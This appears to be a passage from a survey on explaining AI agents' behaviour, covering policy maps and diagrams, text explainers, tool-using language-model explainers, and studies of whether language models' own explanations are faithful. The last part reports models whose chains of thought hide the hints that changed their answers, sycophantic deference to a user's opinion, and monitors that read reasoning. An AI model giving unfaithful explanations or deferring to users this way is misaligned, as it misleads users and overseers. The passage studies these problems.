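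Checking a visible group requires the original data. The simplest test is to calculate the silhouette score from the original distances. *DRtool* uses a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. If two groups are truly separate, the link between them should be much longer than the links inside them. It also helps to repeat the plot with other settings, and with each feature's values shuffled. If the shuffled data form similar groups, the method is probably creating them.

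A group can be meaningful even if its silhouette score is low. When data have many features, nearly all distances can be similar even if the points come from two different sources. In that case, the analyst needs other evidence, such as a measurement that the plot didn't use.

### Maps of an agent's states

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, used t-SNE to map the states that Atari agents visited. For each of 120,000 states per game, they recorded the 512 numbers in the last hidden layer of the agent's network. They coloured the points on the map by features such as the ball's position or the agent's estimate of future reward, and could click on a point to see the game screen for that state.

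Like Towers's search for similar moments, this method needs access to the network's internal activations. It groups screens by how the network represents them. In Breakout, one group contained cases where a bug let the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel. The agent predicted high rewards in these cases, as it did in states with a finished tunnel.

Another part of the Breakout map contained states in which the agent was digging a tunnel on the left. Zahavy and colleagues followed the agent's path and found that once it entered this area, it stayed there until the tunnel was finished. This is stronger evidence of a distinct behaviour than the gap on the plot, because it comes from the order of events in the game.

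In Seaquest, the map separated states mainly by how much oxygen was left and whether the agent had picked up a diver. But having a diver didn't raise the agent's estimate of future reward, even though players get high scores by rescuing divers. So although the network represented divers, it hadn't learned that they were valuable.

### Turning a policy into a diagram

The path through the Breakout map can also be drawn as a diagram, with a box for each group of states and arrows showing how the agent moves between groups. Zahavy and colleagues built such diagrams with a version of k-means that also takes into account the states just before and after each one. They applied it to the t-SNE coordinates and the estimated rewards, so any distortion in the map could carry over into the diagram. None of 10,000 diagrams with random groups scored better on their criteria, which shows only that their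 groups were better than chance.

Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, label the boxes in words. Their method, CAPS, works as follows:

1. The user supplies simple statements about the task, such as "the car is moving fast", and a way to test whether each is true.
2. CAPS records up to 500 steps of the agent's behaviour, with the value it assigns to each state.
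3. A decision tree sorts the states into groups. Cutting the tree at a lower or higher level gives more or fewer groups.
4. CAPS draws an arrow for each observed move from one group to another, with the action and how often it occurred.
5. It labels each group with the statements that are true of enough of its states.

To choose the level l at which to cut the tree, CAPS minimises

$$E_V(l)+\bar H(l)+\lambda\,n(l)$$

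E_V is the error in predicting each group's value from the groups that follow it. H̄ measures how mixed the agent's actions are within a group, and is zero if the agent always does the same thing there. The last term penalises the number of groups n, so λ controls how simple the diagram is.

Liu and colleagues tested it on Mountain Car, where the agent drives a car too weak to accelerate straight up the hill on its right. The agent instead rocks the car back and forth to build momentum. They showed 163 online workers a picture of the car and asked which box it belonged to. They then revealed the correct box and asked what the agent would do next.

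| Diagram shown | Correct box | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not asked | 3% | not asked |
| Topin and Veloso's method | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues' method | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 78% | 87% | 70% |

According to the paper's abstract, users interpreted the policy correctly 80% of the time with CAPS and 10% with the next best method. The detailed results give 70% and 16%. The difference is still large, but neither of the other diagrams had written labels, which may account for much of it. The second question was also easy for anyone who could read the arrows, since everyone knew the right box by then.

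Labels can also be vague. In a task where a cart balances a pole, one CAPS label covers a cart that is moving left or right and is on the left or in the middle. Liu and colleagues also measured how often the diagram's action matched the agent's. In four of the five tasks, CAPS matched the agent about as often as the other two methods did, or more often.

A diagram can also suggest routes that the agent never takes. Suppose half the cars in the middle lane are crossing from the left lane to the right, and the other half from the right lane to the left. A diagram with one box for the middle lane labels each exit arrow 50%. A reader who follows the arrows will think that half the cars from the left lane go back to it, although none do. Splitting the box by the car's previous lane fixes this but makes the diagram larger.

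CAPS also shows how long the agent should take from each box and how likely it is to fail. In a second study, 44 people could ask what would happen if the agent acted differently in Mountain Car. Afterwards, 21 were more confident that they understood the agent and 8 were less confident.

Policies for teams of agents are harder to draw because the diagram has to show which agents wait for others. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested a way of summarising such policies on 20 people. They did better with it than with a baseline summary when answering questions about how the agents coordinated their tasks.

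### PolicyExplainer

Saulières counts only ten works that explain policies through visual analysis, fewer than for any other approach to whole policies. One of them is PolicyExplainer, which Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2022), in *Why?*, designed for people who don't know reinforcement learning. Its screen has eight panels:

- Two bar charts show how often the agent takes each action and receives each reward.
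- A two-dimensional map shows the states, coloured by action.
- A list ranks states by how much better the best action is than the average one.
- Three more panels show the features of chosen states, the agent's path from there, and the Q-value of each action.
- The last panel answers questions.

In PolicyExplainer, a user clicks on the agent's chosen action to ask "why?", drags from it to another action to ask "why not?", or clicks on an action's icon to ask "when?". The answers come from a decision tree trained to imitate the policy. For "why?", PolicyExplainer shows the tree's conditions for the current state as a coloured band across the relevant features. For "why not?", it finds the nearest state in which the agent would take the other action and shows both sets of conditions. For "when?", it shows the three rules that cover the most states.

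In one demonstration, a robot can carry two boxes but always delivers the first before fetching the second. Asking why it didn't pick up the second box shows that it picks up boxes only when it is empty-handed. This answer accurately describes what the robot does but doesn't explain why it learned to do so. The tree agreed with the policy in at least 99% of states, partly because Mishra and colleagues could train it on every state of their small tasks, which would not be possible for a larger task.

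Ten computer science students compared PolicyExplainer with a program that answered in text. All ten preferred the pictures and rated them easier to understand, more trustworthy and less effortful. For "why?" questions, they took an average of 40 seconds with the pictures and 98 with the text. For "when?" questions, they took about 56 seconds with either, but the times for text leave out attempts that people abandoned.

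Everyone who finished a question interpreted the answer correctly, whichever version they used, so the advantage of the pictures was that they took less effort. This may have been because they were shorter rather than because they were pictures. The text program listed every condition under which an action could occur, in long sentences, while PolicyExplainer showed only one or a few rules. Four of the students said they liked the pictures because they were short. A fairer comparison would have put the same few rules into a couple of plain sentences.

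## Text written by an outside explainer

Describing a policy in a few plain sentences means choosing which conditions to mention. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presented an early automatic method that enabled robots to answer co-workers' questions, such as when a robot would take a certain action.

### From recorded states to a sentence

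The method relies on *predicates*, statements that are either true or false of a state. Suppose the programmer of the lane-changing car supplies three: the exit is near, a lorry is ahead, and the right lane is clear. Every recorded state then falls into one of 2³ = 8 combinations. To answer "when do you move right?", the method collects the combinations in which the car did so:

| Exit near | Lorry ahead | Right lane clear |
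|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | Yes |

It then looks for a short logical expression that covers these combinations and no others. It can merge two combinations that differ in only one predicate, because that predicate makes no difference to them. The top two rows differ only in the lorry, so they become "exit near and right lane clear". The bottom two differ only in the exit, so they become "no lorry ahead and right lane clear". A template turns the result into a sentence: "I move right when the exit is near and the right lane is clear, or when no lorry is ahead and the right lane is clear."

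The explanation can contain only what the predicates cover. If the car also responds to rain and nobody supplied a predicate for rain, the explanation will leave out the rain.

Hayes and Shah applied their method to both hand-written and learned controllers. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) point out in *ASQ-IT* that the method requires annotations in the agent's code, and that Hayes and Shah demonstrated it on example cases without a user study.

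Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, identify further problems. The computation grows exponentially with the number of predicates, and 20 predicates give more than a million combinations. Rare actions can also leave the method with nothing to report. If the car had swerved right just once in each of the other five combinations, the expression would cover every state. This happened with Mountain Car and the pole-balancing task CartPole, where the method produced no explanation from 10,000 recorded steps. Mountain Car's state has only two features, position and speed, so dividing each into "low" and "high" gives just four combinations.

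### Turning the text back into rules

Terra and colleagues avoid this by ignoring rare cases. For each action, their method groups similar states with k-means and keeps the most frequent combinations, up to 70% of each group. It then reports the features that have the same level in all the combinations it kept. They also tried finer scales, such as five levels from "very low" to "very high".

Terra and colleagues use a language model to translate the user's question into a database query, but they generate the answer from a template. They had tried three language models for writing the answer, and all three left out some of the data.

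Researchers check the text by converting it back into rules. If a state fits conditions listed under several actions, the rules select the action that the agent took most often under those conditions. The researchers can then compare the rules' choices with the agent's recorded actions, or use the rules to perform the task in the agent's place.

In Mountain Car, a version with five levels matched the agent's action in 92% of recorded states and sometimes got the car up the hill. In CartPole, the rules matched 73% of actions on average but reached only about 17% of the best score. A few wrong pushes can topple the pole, so a text can describe most of an agent's actions correctly and still leave out what makes the agent successful.

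The two tests can even disagree about which text is better. In a simulated phone network, an agent tilts antennas to improve the signal:

| Source of the rules | Actions matched | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hayes and Shah's method | 72% | 10.54 |
| Terra and colleagues, two levels | 70% | 10.88 |
| Terra and colleagues, six levels | 80% | 10.10 |
| The agent itself | – | 11.08 |

The six-level text describes the agent best but performs worst as a controller. It is also hard to read because it contains about 20 conditions, each combining several features. Terra and colleagues did not test whether people could use it.

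Rules can also help to compare agents. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) notes that policies with equal returns may follow very different strategies.

### Reasons a person might have given

Template sentences sound stiff. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, instead aimed for the explanation a person would give for making the same move. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud while playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. They used 225 explained moves to write a grammar that could generate many more, and trained a translation network to turn game states and actions into sentences.

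On three maps, 69% to 80% of the network's sentences fitted the rule the grammar would have applied. This shows that the network learned how people talk about such moves, but it doesn't explain why the agent made them. Ehsan and colleagues state that their explanations need not reflect the agent's decision process.

For a larger study, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected explanations of over 2,000 moves from 60 players. They trained two versions of the network, one with the seven-by-seven block of squares around the frog as input and one with the whole board. They had found that a simple reinforcement-learning agent can play well with only the smaller area, so the whole-board version could produce explanations that mention objects outside such an agent's input.

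Most participants still preferred the whole-board explanations. Of 65 people, 48 said these gave them more confidence in the agent, while 15 chose the small-window ones. The result was similar when they imagined a robot that had just made a mistake (46 to 17). They liked the extra detail and the impression that the agent was planning ahead.

In a separate study, 128 people rated the generated sentences well above randomly chosen ones. But the moves in the videos came from human players, so there were no agent's reasons to check the sentences against. Some participants judged the sentences by asking, "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?" That question is a reasonable test of whether an explanation is plausible, but not of whether it is faithful.

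### Language models as writers and as translators

Language models can explain an agent's actions in text without a collection of spoken explanations to learn from. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) records an agent's states and actions, trains a decision tree to imitate them, and gives a language model a description based on the tree. The resulting explanation can be wrong if the tree misrepresents the agent or the text misrepresents the tree.

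Users may not catch these errors. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), which also works from a decision tree, examined hallucinations, or statements the language model made up. Hallucinations generally didn't correlate with how helpful people found an explanation or how well they predicted the agent's next action. Interviews suggested that some people didn't mind the false statements, and a separate test suggested that people failed to notice them. Either way, helpfulness ratings are a poor way to identify false explanations.

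*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for explaining classifiers that uses a language model only to translate users' questions into short programs. If a doctor asks how lowering glucose by ten would change a diabetes prediction for men over twenty, the program selects those patients, changes their glucose and runs the classifier again. The system then uses templates to put the results into words, so the language model cannot add claims to the answer.

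TalkToModel also chooses between methods of ranking the important features. It adds small random changes to the features that a method ranks highest and measures how much the prediction moves:

$$\text{Fudge}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|f(x)-f(x+\epsilon_n\odot m)\big|$$

Here f(x) is the original prediction, ε_n is a random change, and m is 1 for the features under test and 0 for the rest. TalkToModel calculates this score for the top feature, then for the top two, and so on up to half the features, and adds up the results. Suppose one method ranks glucose first and weight second, and scores 0.08 for the top feature and 0.10 for the top two. Another ranks age first and glucose second, and scores 0.01 and 0.09. The totals are 0.18 and 0.10, so TalkToModel shows the user the first ranking, which is the better of the two but could still be poor.

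TalkToModel can translate a question into the wrong program without anyone noticing. It blocks any program that breaks its grammar, so a mistranslated question still gets a fluent answer, but to a different question. On test questions for three data sets, the best language model produced exactly the right program 64% to 77% of the time. For combinations of operations it had not seen in training, this fell to between 24% and 51%.

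In a study with 45 healthcare workers, people using TalkToModel correctly answered 92% of the questions they completed, compared with 66% for people using a dashboard of charts. Across all participants, the median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. The questions asked for facts that both tools could display, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a given patient. The study therefore shows that TalkToModel makes explanations easier to find, but didn't test whether those explanations were true of the classifier.

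### Agents that explain agents

*TalkToAgent* gives language models more freedom. It answers questions about a reinforcement-learning agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks, in addition to splitting up the reward function as described earlier. One language model picks the explanation tool, another writes code, a third checks the code, a fourth helps repair it and a fifth explains the resulting charts.

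This makes vaguer questions possible. A user can ask what would have happened if the agent had been more conservative, without naming any pump voltages. The language model turns "conservative" into a number α between 0 and 1, which smooths the agent's original voltages v into new ones u:

$$u_t=u_{t-1}+\alpha\,(v_t-u_{t-1})$$

If the original voltages were 4, 8 and 8, an α of 0.5 gives 4, 6 and 7. A simulator then shows how these voltages would have affected the water levels. Users can also ask for a comparison with a different type of controller, such as one that only switches the pumps on and off, and the language model writes a program for that controller.

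With GPT-4.1, *TalkToAgent* matched questions to the right tool 96.7% of the time. This figure doesn't cover what the language model writes about the chart. The tool may also be unreliable, in which case a well-written summary makes its mistakes more convincing.

### Testing each claim on the agent

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called FAX. A language model plans which tools to use, runs them and writes a draft explanation. The tools include SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, and HIGHLIGHTS, which picks important moments from the current game. FAX then treats the draft as a set of hypotheses and tests them on the agent.

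The language model then splits the draft into separate claims and notes the evidence for each. Claims that depend only on SHAP, HIGHLIGHTS or the model's own background knowledge need testing, and only two tools can settle them. One edits the state and runs the agent on the edited state, and the other searches for an edit that changes the agent's action. Kim and colleagues call these tools "inherently faithful" because they show what the agent did when it was run, not an estimate.

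In one of their examples, the draft claims that an agent made a stone pickaxe because it gives priority to gathering iron. If so, removing the iron from the state should change the action. FAX makes the edit, runs the agent and gives the claim one of three labels:

- *Refuted*: the agent makes the pickaxe anyway. The final text drops or rewrites the claim.
- *Corroborated*: the action changes as predicted. The final text can keep the claim.
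- *Inconclusive*: the edit was invalid or the result ambiguous. The final text leaves the claim out or marks it as uncertain.

Each claim gets up to three such tests.

To evaluate FAX, Kim and colleagues built CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, a set of tests based on the survival game Crafter. They trained three agents with different rewards. One looks for diamonds, one hoards items and one loses points for attacking monsters. The agents can take the same action for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game isn't enough to explain why an agent took an action.

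The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with an agent, a game state and a question, such as "Why does the model collect wood?" or "When will the model sleep?". A language model called the evaluator reads an explanation and writes five tests. In each test, it changes the game state and uses the explanation to predict the agent's action. The researchers then run the agent on the changed states, and the faithfulness score is the share of predictions that are correct. The evaluator also rates how informative and fluent the explanation is.

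| Method | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs without a language model | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model with free use of tools | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| FAX without the tests | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| FAX with general reflection instead of tests | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Giving the language model tools made almost no difference to its faithfulness. Its texts scored no better than the raw tool outputs, although they were far easier to read. Asking it to reconsider its draft, known as general reflection, left the score practically unchanged. When Kim and colleagues scored different versions of the same drafts together, FAX beat general reflection by 0.22 and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

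This is good evidence that the gain comes from consulting the agent, but weaker evidence that it comes from testing specific claims, because no comparison method ran the agent equally often on edits unrelated to the claims being tested. FAX also processes about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 without the tests.

### What a score of 0.46 means

A score of 0.46 for FAX's explanations means that 46% of the evaluator's predictions were correct, not that 46% of the sentences are true. A prediction can fail even when the sentence behind it is true. For example, "the car moves right when the exit is near" may describe an agent fairly. But if the evaluator moves the exit closer and overlooks a lorry blocking the right lane, the agent will stay where it is and the prediction will be wrong. A false sentence can also lead to a correct prediction by luck, and some sentences are never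 tested.

The score also depends on which evaluator makes the predictions. With a smaller language model as the evaluator, FAX scored 0.28 and the next best method 0.17. A second round of scoring with the same evaluator gave FAX 0.40 instead of 0.46 because the evaluator wrote new tests, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than their exact scores.

Each explanation gets its own tests, so a text that makes a few simple claims may face easier tests than one that describes a broad strategy. The benchmark may also favour FAX, because both the benchmark and FAX work by editing states. If FAX finds that the agent collects wood when its inventory is empty and states this in its explanation, the evaluator can turn that statement directly into a test. Kim and colleagues gave less weight to tests copied from the explanation in a separate experiment with classifiers, but not in the scoring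 for Crafter. They also did not ask people to predict the agents' actions, so it remains unknown whether FAX's explanations help people do this.

### When the explainer already knows the task

The experiment with classifiers used the same three data sets as TalkToModel, which cover diabetes, credit risk and reoffending. The score measured only how well an explanation predicted whether a change would raise or lower the classifier's output, so guessing would score about 0.5. The language model without tools scored highest at 0.74, followed by FAX at 0.70 and TalkToModel at 0.65.

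The explainer had never queried the classifiers, but it had learned in training that high glucose is a sign of diabetes, and a classifier trained on real patients learns the same thing. A good description of diabetes therefore passes for a good description of the classifier. The test distinguishes the two only when the classifier has learned something unusual, which is when a user most needs an explanation.

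Kim and colleagues checked this by removing the most important feature from each data set, such as glucose, and retraining the classifiers. The language model's background knowledge now pointed to a feature that the classifier no longer used. The language model's score fell from 0.74 to 0.60 in the paper's tables, or 0.68 in its text, while FAX scored 0.71. The language model did much worse on reoffending but slightly better on diabetes, perhaps because other familiar features took over from glucose.

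These results also limit what we can conclude from the gain in Crafter. On the original classifiers, FAX did no better than the version without tests, which scored 0.71.

### Claims that an edit cannot settle

Even in Crafter, a refuted claim can be true. Like SARFA, FAX can fail when two lorries block the same lane. If it removes only the nearer one, it will wrongly reject the claim that this lorry was enough to keep the car in its lane.

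Tests can easily corroborate a false general claim by chance. If "the agent never attacks monsters" holds in only 90% of the relevant states, three independent tests will still all support it 73% of the time. Kim and colleagues warn that "verified" does not mean guaranteed, since FAX checks particular claims in particular states.

Some claims are about training. The peaceful agent may avoid monsters because it lost points for attacking them, but editing the game state cannot confirm that. Edits show how the trained agent responds, and it would respond the same way if it had learned to avoid monsters for another reason.

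Claims about long-term plans are even harder to check. An explanation might be that the agent is collecting wood to build a table, so that it can make a pickaxe and eventually mine a diamond. FAX can put the wood in the agent's inventory and check whether the agent stops collecting it. Stopping would fit the plan, but it would equally fit a habit of collecting wood whenever the agent has little of it. FAX scored 0.48 on questions about plans, but each of those tests checked only a single action.

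Testing the whole sequence would require a simulator. An explainer could let the agent play on from many similar states and count how often the table, the pickaxe and the diamond follow. The explainer could also put a diamond within reach halfway through and check whether the agent skips the steps it no longer needs. Even if it did, "plan" would be a loose term for what these agents do, because their networks choose each action from the current observation and have no memory in which to store a plan. An explainer can truthfully offer, at most, a forecast of what the agent will probably do next.

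## Language models explaining themselves

FAX uses a language model to explain a separate agent. Language models can also write explanations of their own answers, which a Pacman agent or a clustering algorithm cannot do, but they are the same general kind of black box. Developers train a network to predict the next token of unlabelled text, and then often train it further by reinforcement learning, with rewards for good answers. The result is a policy in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

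When asked "why did you answer that?", a language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other output, by continuing the text. Its training text contains many examples of people giving reasons, so it can write a convincing reason whether or not that reason affected its answer.

### Reasons before and after the answer

An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it. Many models write out their reasoning first, as a *chain of thought*, and this text can influence the answer because the model continues from it. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, call the answer's dependence on this text *causal faithfulness* and distinguish it from *explanatory faithfulness*, which is whether the text reflects what drove the decision.

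Reasoning written before an answer can still fail the second test. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time and, in its chain of thought, cited the show's success as the reason. But the show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts, although the show was just as successful.

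### Adding a hint

Moving the show down the list is a counterfactual test. Cheah and colleagues use a version that also checks the explanation:

1. Give the model a question and record its answer.
2. Add one factor to the prompt, such as a hint, and record the new answer.
3. Count the factor as influential if the answer changed.
4. Get an explanation of the new answer and check whether it mentions the factor.

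In one case, researchers gave Qwen3-8B a sentence about a bicyclist riding down the road in a helmet and black jacket, and asked whether one can infer that he is fixing his bike. The model answered "no". When they added "My colleague said the answer is C", where C stood for "maybe", the model answered "maybe". It explained that the text doesn't mention the bicyclist fixing his bike. The hint had changed the answer, but the explanation didn't mention the hint. The model had given almost the same reason for "no", so that reason can't account for the change.

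A faithful explanation mentions influential factors and leaves out the others. Over many cases, the score is the correlation between influence and mention:

$$\phi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here a is the number of influential factors that the explanations mention and b is the number they omit, while c and d are the corresponding numbers for factors without influence. Suppose 100 hints were influential and 100 were not. If the explanations mention 80 of the influential hints and 20 of the others, φ is (6,400 − 400)/10,000 = 0.6. A model that mentions every hint, or none, scores zero.

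The test covers only the factor the researchers added. It doesn't show why the model gave its original answer, or which training data led it to follow colleagues.

### Predicting the next answer

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that planted hints reveal less as newer models stop being misled by them. They ask instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar, realistic questions.

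They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven data sets. Six of these describe people and ask for a prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and the two people in a pair differ in at most two features. The seventh contains dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit. The observer, another language model, sees the first question and its answer and predicts the answer to the second question, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

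$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

With GPT-5.2's explanations, the average accuracy of five observers rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, a score of 9.55/27.5, or about 35%. All 18 models had positive average scores, from 11% to 37%. Average scores varied more between data sets, from 6% on the dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. On the dilemmas, explanations from the mid-sized Gemma 3 12B made predictions worse, with a score of −30%.

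In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, though the observers might have been wrong in some of these cases without them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

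Part of the overall gain came from observers wrongly predicting a changed answer less often. They made this error in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same when they had no explanation, and in 12% to 20% when they had one.

A more serious doubt is whether the explanation has to come from the model itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The score fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, and by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points for the other four families. They conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The difference is consistent but small, and about nine tenths of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation.

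### Reasoning that carries over

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, also swapped texts between models, but did so to test whether one model's reasoning leads another to the same answer. They took one model's chain of thought, used a separate model to delete any stated answer, and put the rest where the receiving model's own reasoning would go.

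On 100 medical calculations, agreement among five models rose from 25% to as much as 66%. On a task that involved inferring an instruction from examples, it rose from 54% to 62%. The models also agreed on more wrong answers. One of them, GPT-OSS-20B, got 43% of the calculations right using its own reasoning and 24% using the smallest model's reasoning.

Agreement can increase without accuracy improving. After further training by reinforcement learning, one small DeepSeek model's reasoning produced 39% agreement among the five models, up from 11%, but their average accuracy with that reasoning stayed at about 30%. In a survey, 15 researchers tended to prefer the kinds of reasoning that produced more agreement, although the survey compared only four kinds.

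These results show that reasoning text can influence the model that reads it, but not that the text reflects what drove the answer of the model that wrote it. Pal and colleagues treat these as different properties. "It was first on the list" would have been a more faithful reason for choosing *Phineas and Ferb*, but "it was a big hit" would probably lead more models to the same choice.

### Rewarding disclosure

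Cheah and colleagues turned the hint test into a reward for reinforcement learning. An explanation earns 1 point if it mentions an influential factor or omits one that had no influence, and 0 otherwise. Half the factors were influential, so always mentioning them would earn a point only half the time. They trained two eight-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. One version of each was trained on hints from people such as friends and teachers, and another on single words inserted into the question, such as "robustly".

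The table gives φ. The first two columns cover new questions from the data sets used in training, and the last covers the other kind of change.

| Model and training | Before | After | After, new data sets | After, other kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, hints | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Llama, words | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Qwen, hints | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Qwen, words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

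Training on hints carried over to new data sets, especially for Qwen, while training on words hardly did. The only clear transfer between the two kinds of change was in Llama, where training on hints raised the score for words from 0.05 to 0.18. Qwen's score for words stayed at 0.21. The paper's text reports Llama's transfer in the opposite direction, from words to hints, and suggests that the model may have learned an abstract rule. But in the paper's table, training on words raised Llama's score for hints only from 0.04 to 0.06.

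An explanation can also mention an influence without revealing that it changed the answer. After training on hints, Qwen's explanation in the bicyclist case ended by stating that the colleague's answer was correct. Qwen got the point for this, but a reader still wouldn't know that the model would have answered "no" without the colleague. In another case, the inserted word was "tutorially", and Llama got the point by repeating the answer option that contained it.

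Cheah and colleagues also labelled the influential factors only once, before training. Training may have changed some of the answers and made those labels out of date, but they did not measure how often this happened.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, set a stricter condition, rewarding a model's chain of thought if a second model can use it to predict what the first would have answered without the hint. In one example, a woman has eaten the doughnut her husband was saving, and the user hints that this was no big deal. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed without giving the user's opinion as its reason. After training, it reasoned that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, but "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". It still deferred to the user, because the training rewards disclosing the user's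 influence rather than resisting it.

On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, a monitor reading the reasoning detected 12% of the influential hints before training. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Prediction improved by only about 2 percentage points when the second question was an ordinary variation on the first, with no hint. For a larger model, Qwen3-235B, the monitor's score rose from 34% to 72% on hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on hints against one.

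### Has the model learned about itself?

A model could earn these rewards with a simple rule, such as mentioning the colleague whenever it gives the colleague's answer and the evidence for that answer looks weak. The rule is about how models respond to hints, and a model can follow it without any insight into its own workings. The poor transfer in both studies supports this objection. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between hints and ordinary variations, and suggest that such training may need a wide variety of data.

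Karvonen and colleagues supplied that variety. An AI agent looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the causes. One model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers turned such experiments on Qwen3-8B into about 37,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour, then trained the model to answer them.

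They then tested the model on hints, which this training had not targeted. In one test, the user stated an opinion and asked for a moral judgement. Before training, the model always said that removing the opinion would change its verdict, whether or not this was true. After training, it gave this answer in 82% of the cases where it was true and 9% of those where it was false. On exam questions the figures were 83% and 53%, so the training transferred to both kinds of question, but less well to exam questions.

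This is evidence against a rule that works only for hints, but another model might learn the same things from the same data. To check, Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on the facts about Qwen, and Qwen on the facts about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. They found no sign of *privileged access*, meaning information about a model that only the model itself can use. They note that an earlier study of hints did find it with the same two models, and that any advantage may take more data to appear in their more varied task.

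Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence on the other side in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answers would change without a hint or other cue, and added a penalty to keep its ordinary answers close to the original ones. The answers still drifted a little, so some training labels no longer described the model. A model that had memorised its labels would have repeated them, but in these cases the explanations matched the model's current behaviour 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals of users' requests. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

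Guo and colleagues also copied internal activity from one prompt to another and found that the answer and the explanation tended to shift together, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that an explanation can depend on some of the same internal activity as the answer within a familiar task. That is compatible with Karvonen and colleagues' finding that a model had no advantage over an outsider across many kinds of behaviour.

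Answering yes or no to a suggested cause is also easier than naming the cause. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write full explanations of their odd behaviour. Before training, the explanations did not help observers predict the effects of edits. After training, they helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Mayne and colleagues found larger benefits, probably because their questions listed a few features, whereas Karvonen and colleagues' prompts were often long and had many possible causes.

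Anyone who can edit the prompt and rerun the model can observe the effect directly, without relying on the model's self-explanation. Karvonen and colleagues point out that self-explanations would be most valuable where no clean edit exists, for instance when a model behaves well and we want to know whether it recognised that it was being tested. The accuracy of self-explanations about hints is only indirect evidence of whether to believe them in such cases.

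## When to explain, and letting the user ask and correct

An accurate explanation can still come too late to be useful, or answer a question the user didn't have. Most methods so far explain an output after it appears, and their designers decided in advance what to show. Researchers have also tested explanations that come before a failure, and systems in which the user picks the question or edits the answer.

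### Explaining a failure before it happens

In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) compared reactive and proactive explanations from a robot that helps to assemble gearbox kits. The robot picks up a screw from a bin and places it in a tray, the caddy. An experimenter disrupted this by emptying the bin, moving the bin or putting the caddy out of reach. The robot then did one of three things:

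- *Baseline*: after failing, it said only that it could not complete its task.
- *Reactive*: after failing, it named the step that had gone wrong, as in "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw."
- *Proactive*: before attempting a step that was likely to fail, it named the problem and the step it would be unable to do.

The researchers recruited 224 people online and kept 186, excluding most of the others for failing attention checks. Each person watched three videos, which together covered all three behaviours and all three problems. After each video, they rated the robot from 1 to 7 and chose the cause of the failure from a list.

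| Measure | Baseline | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
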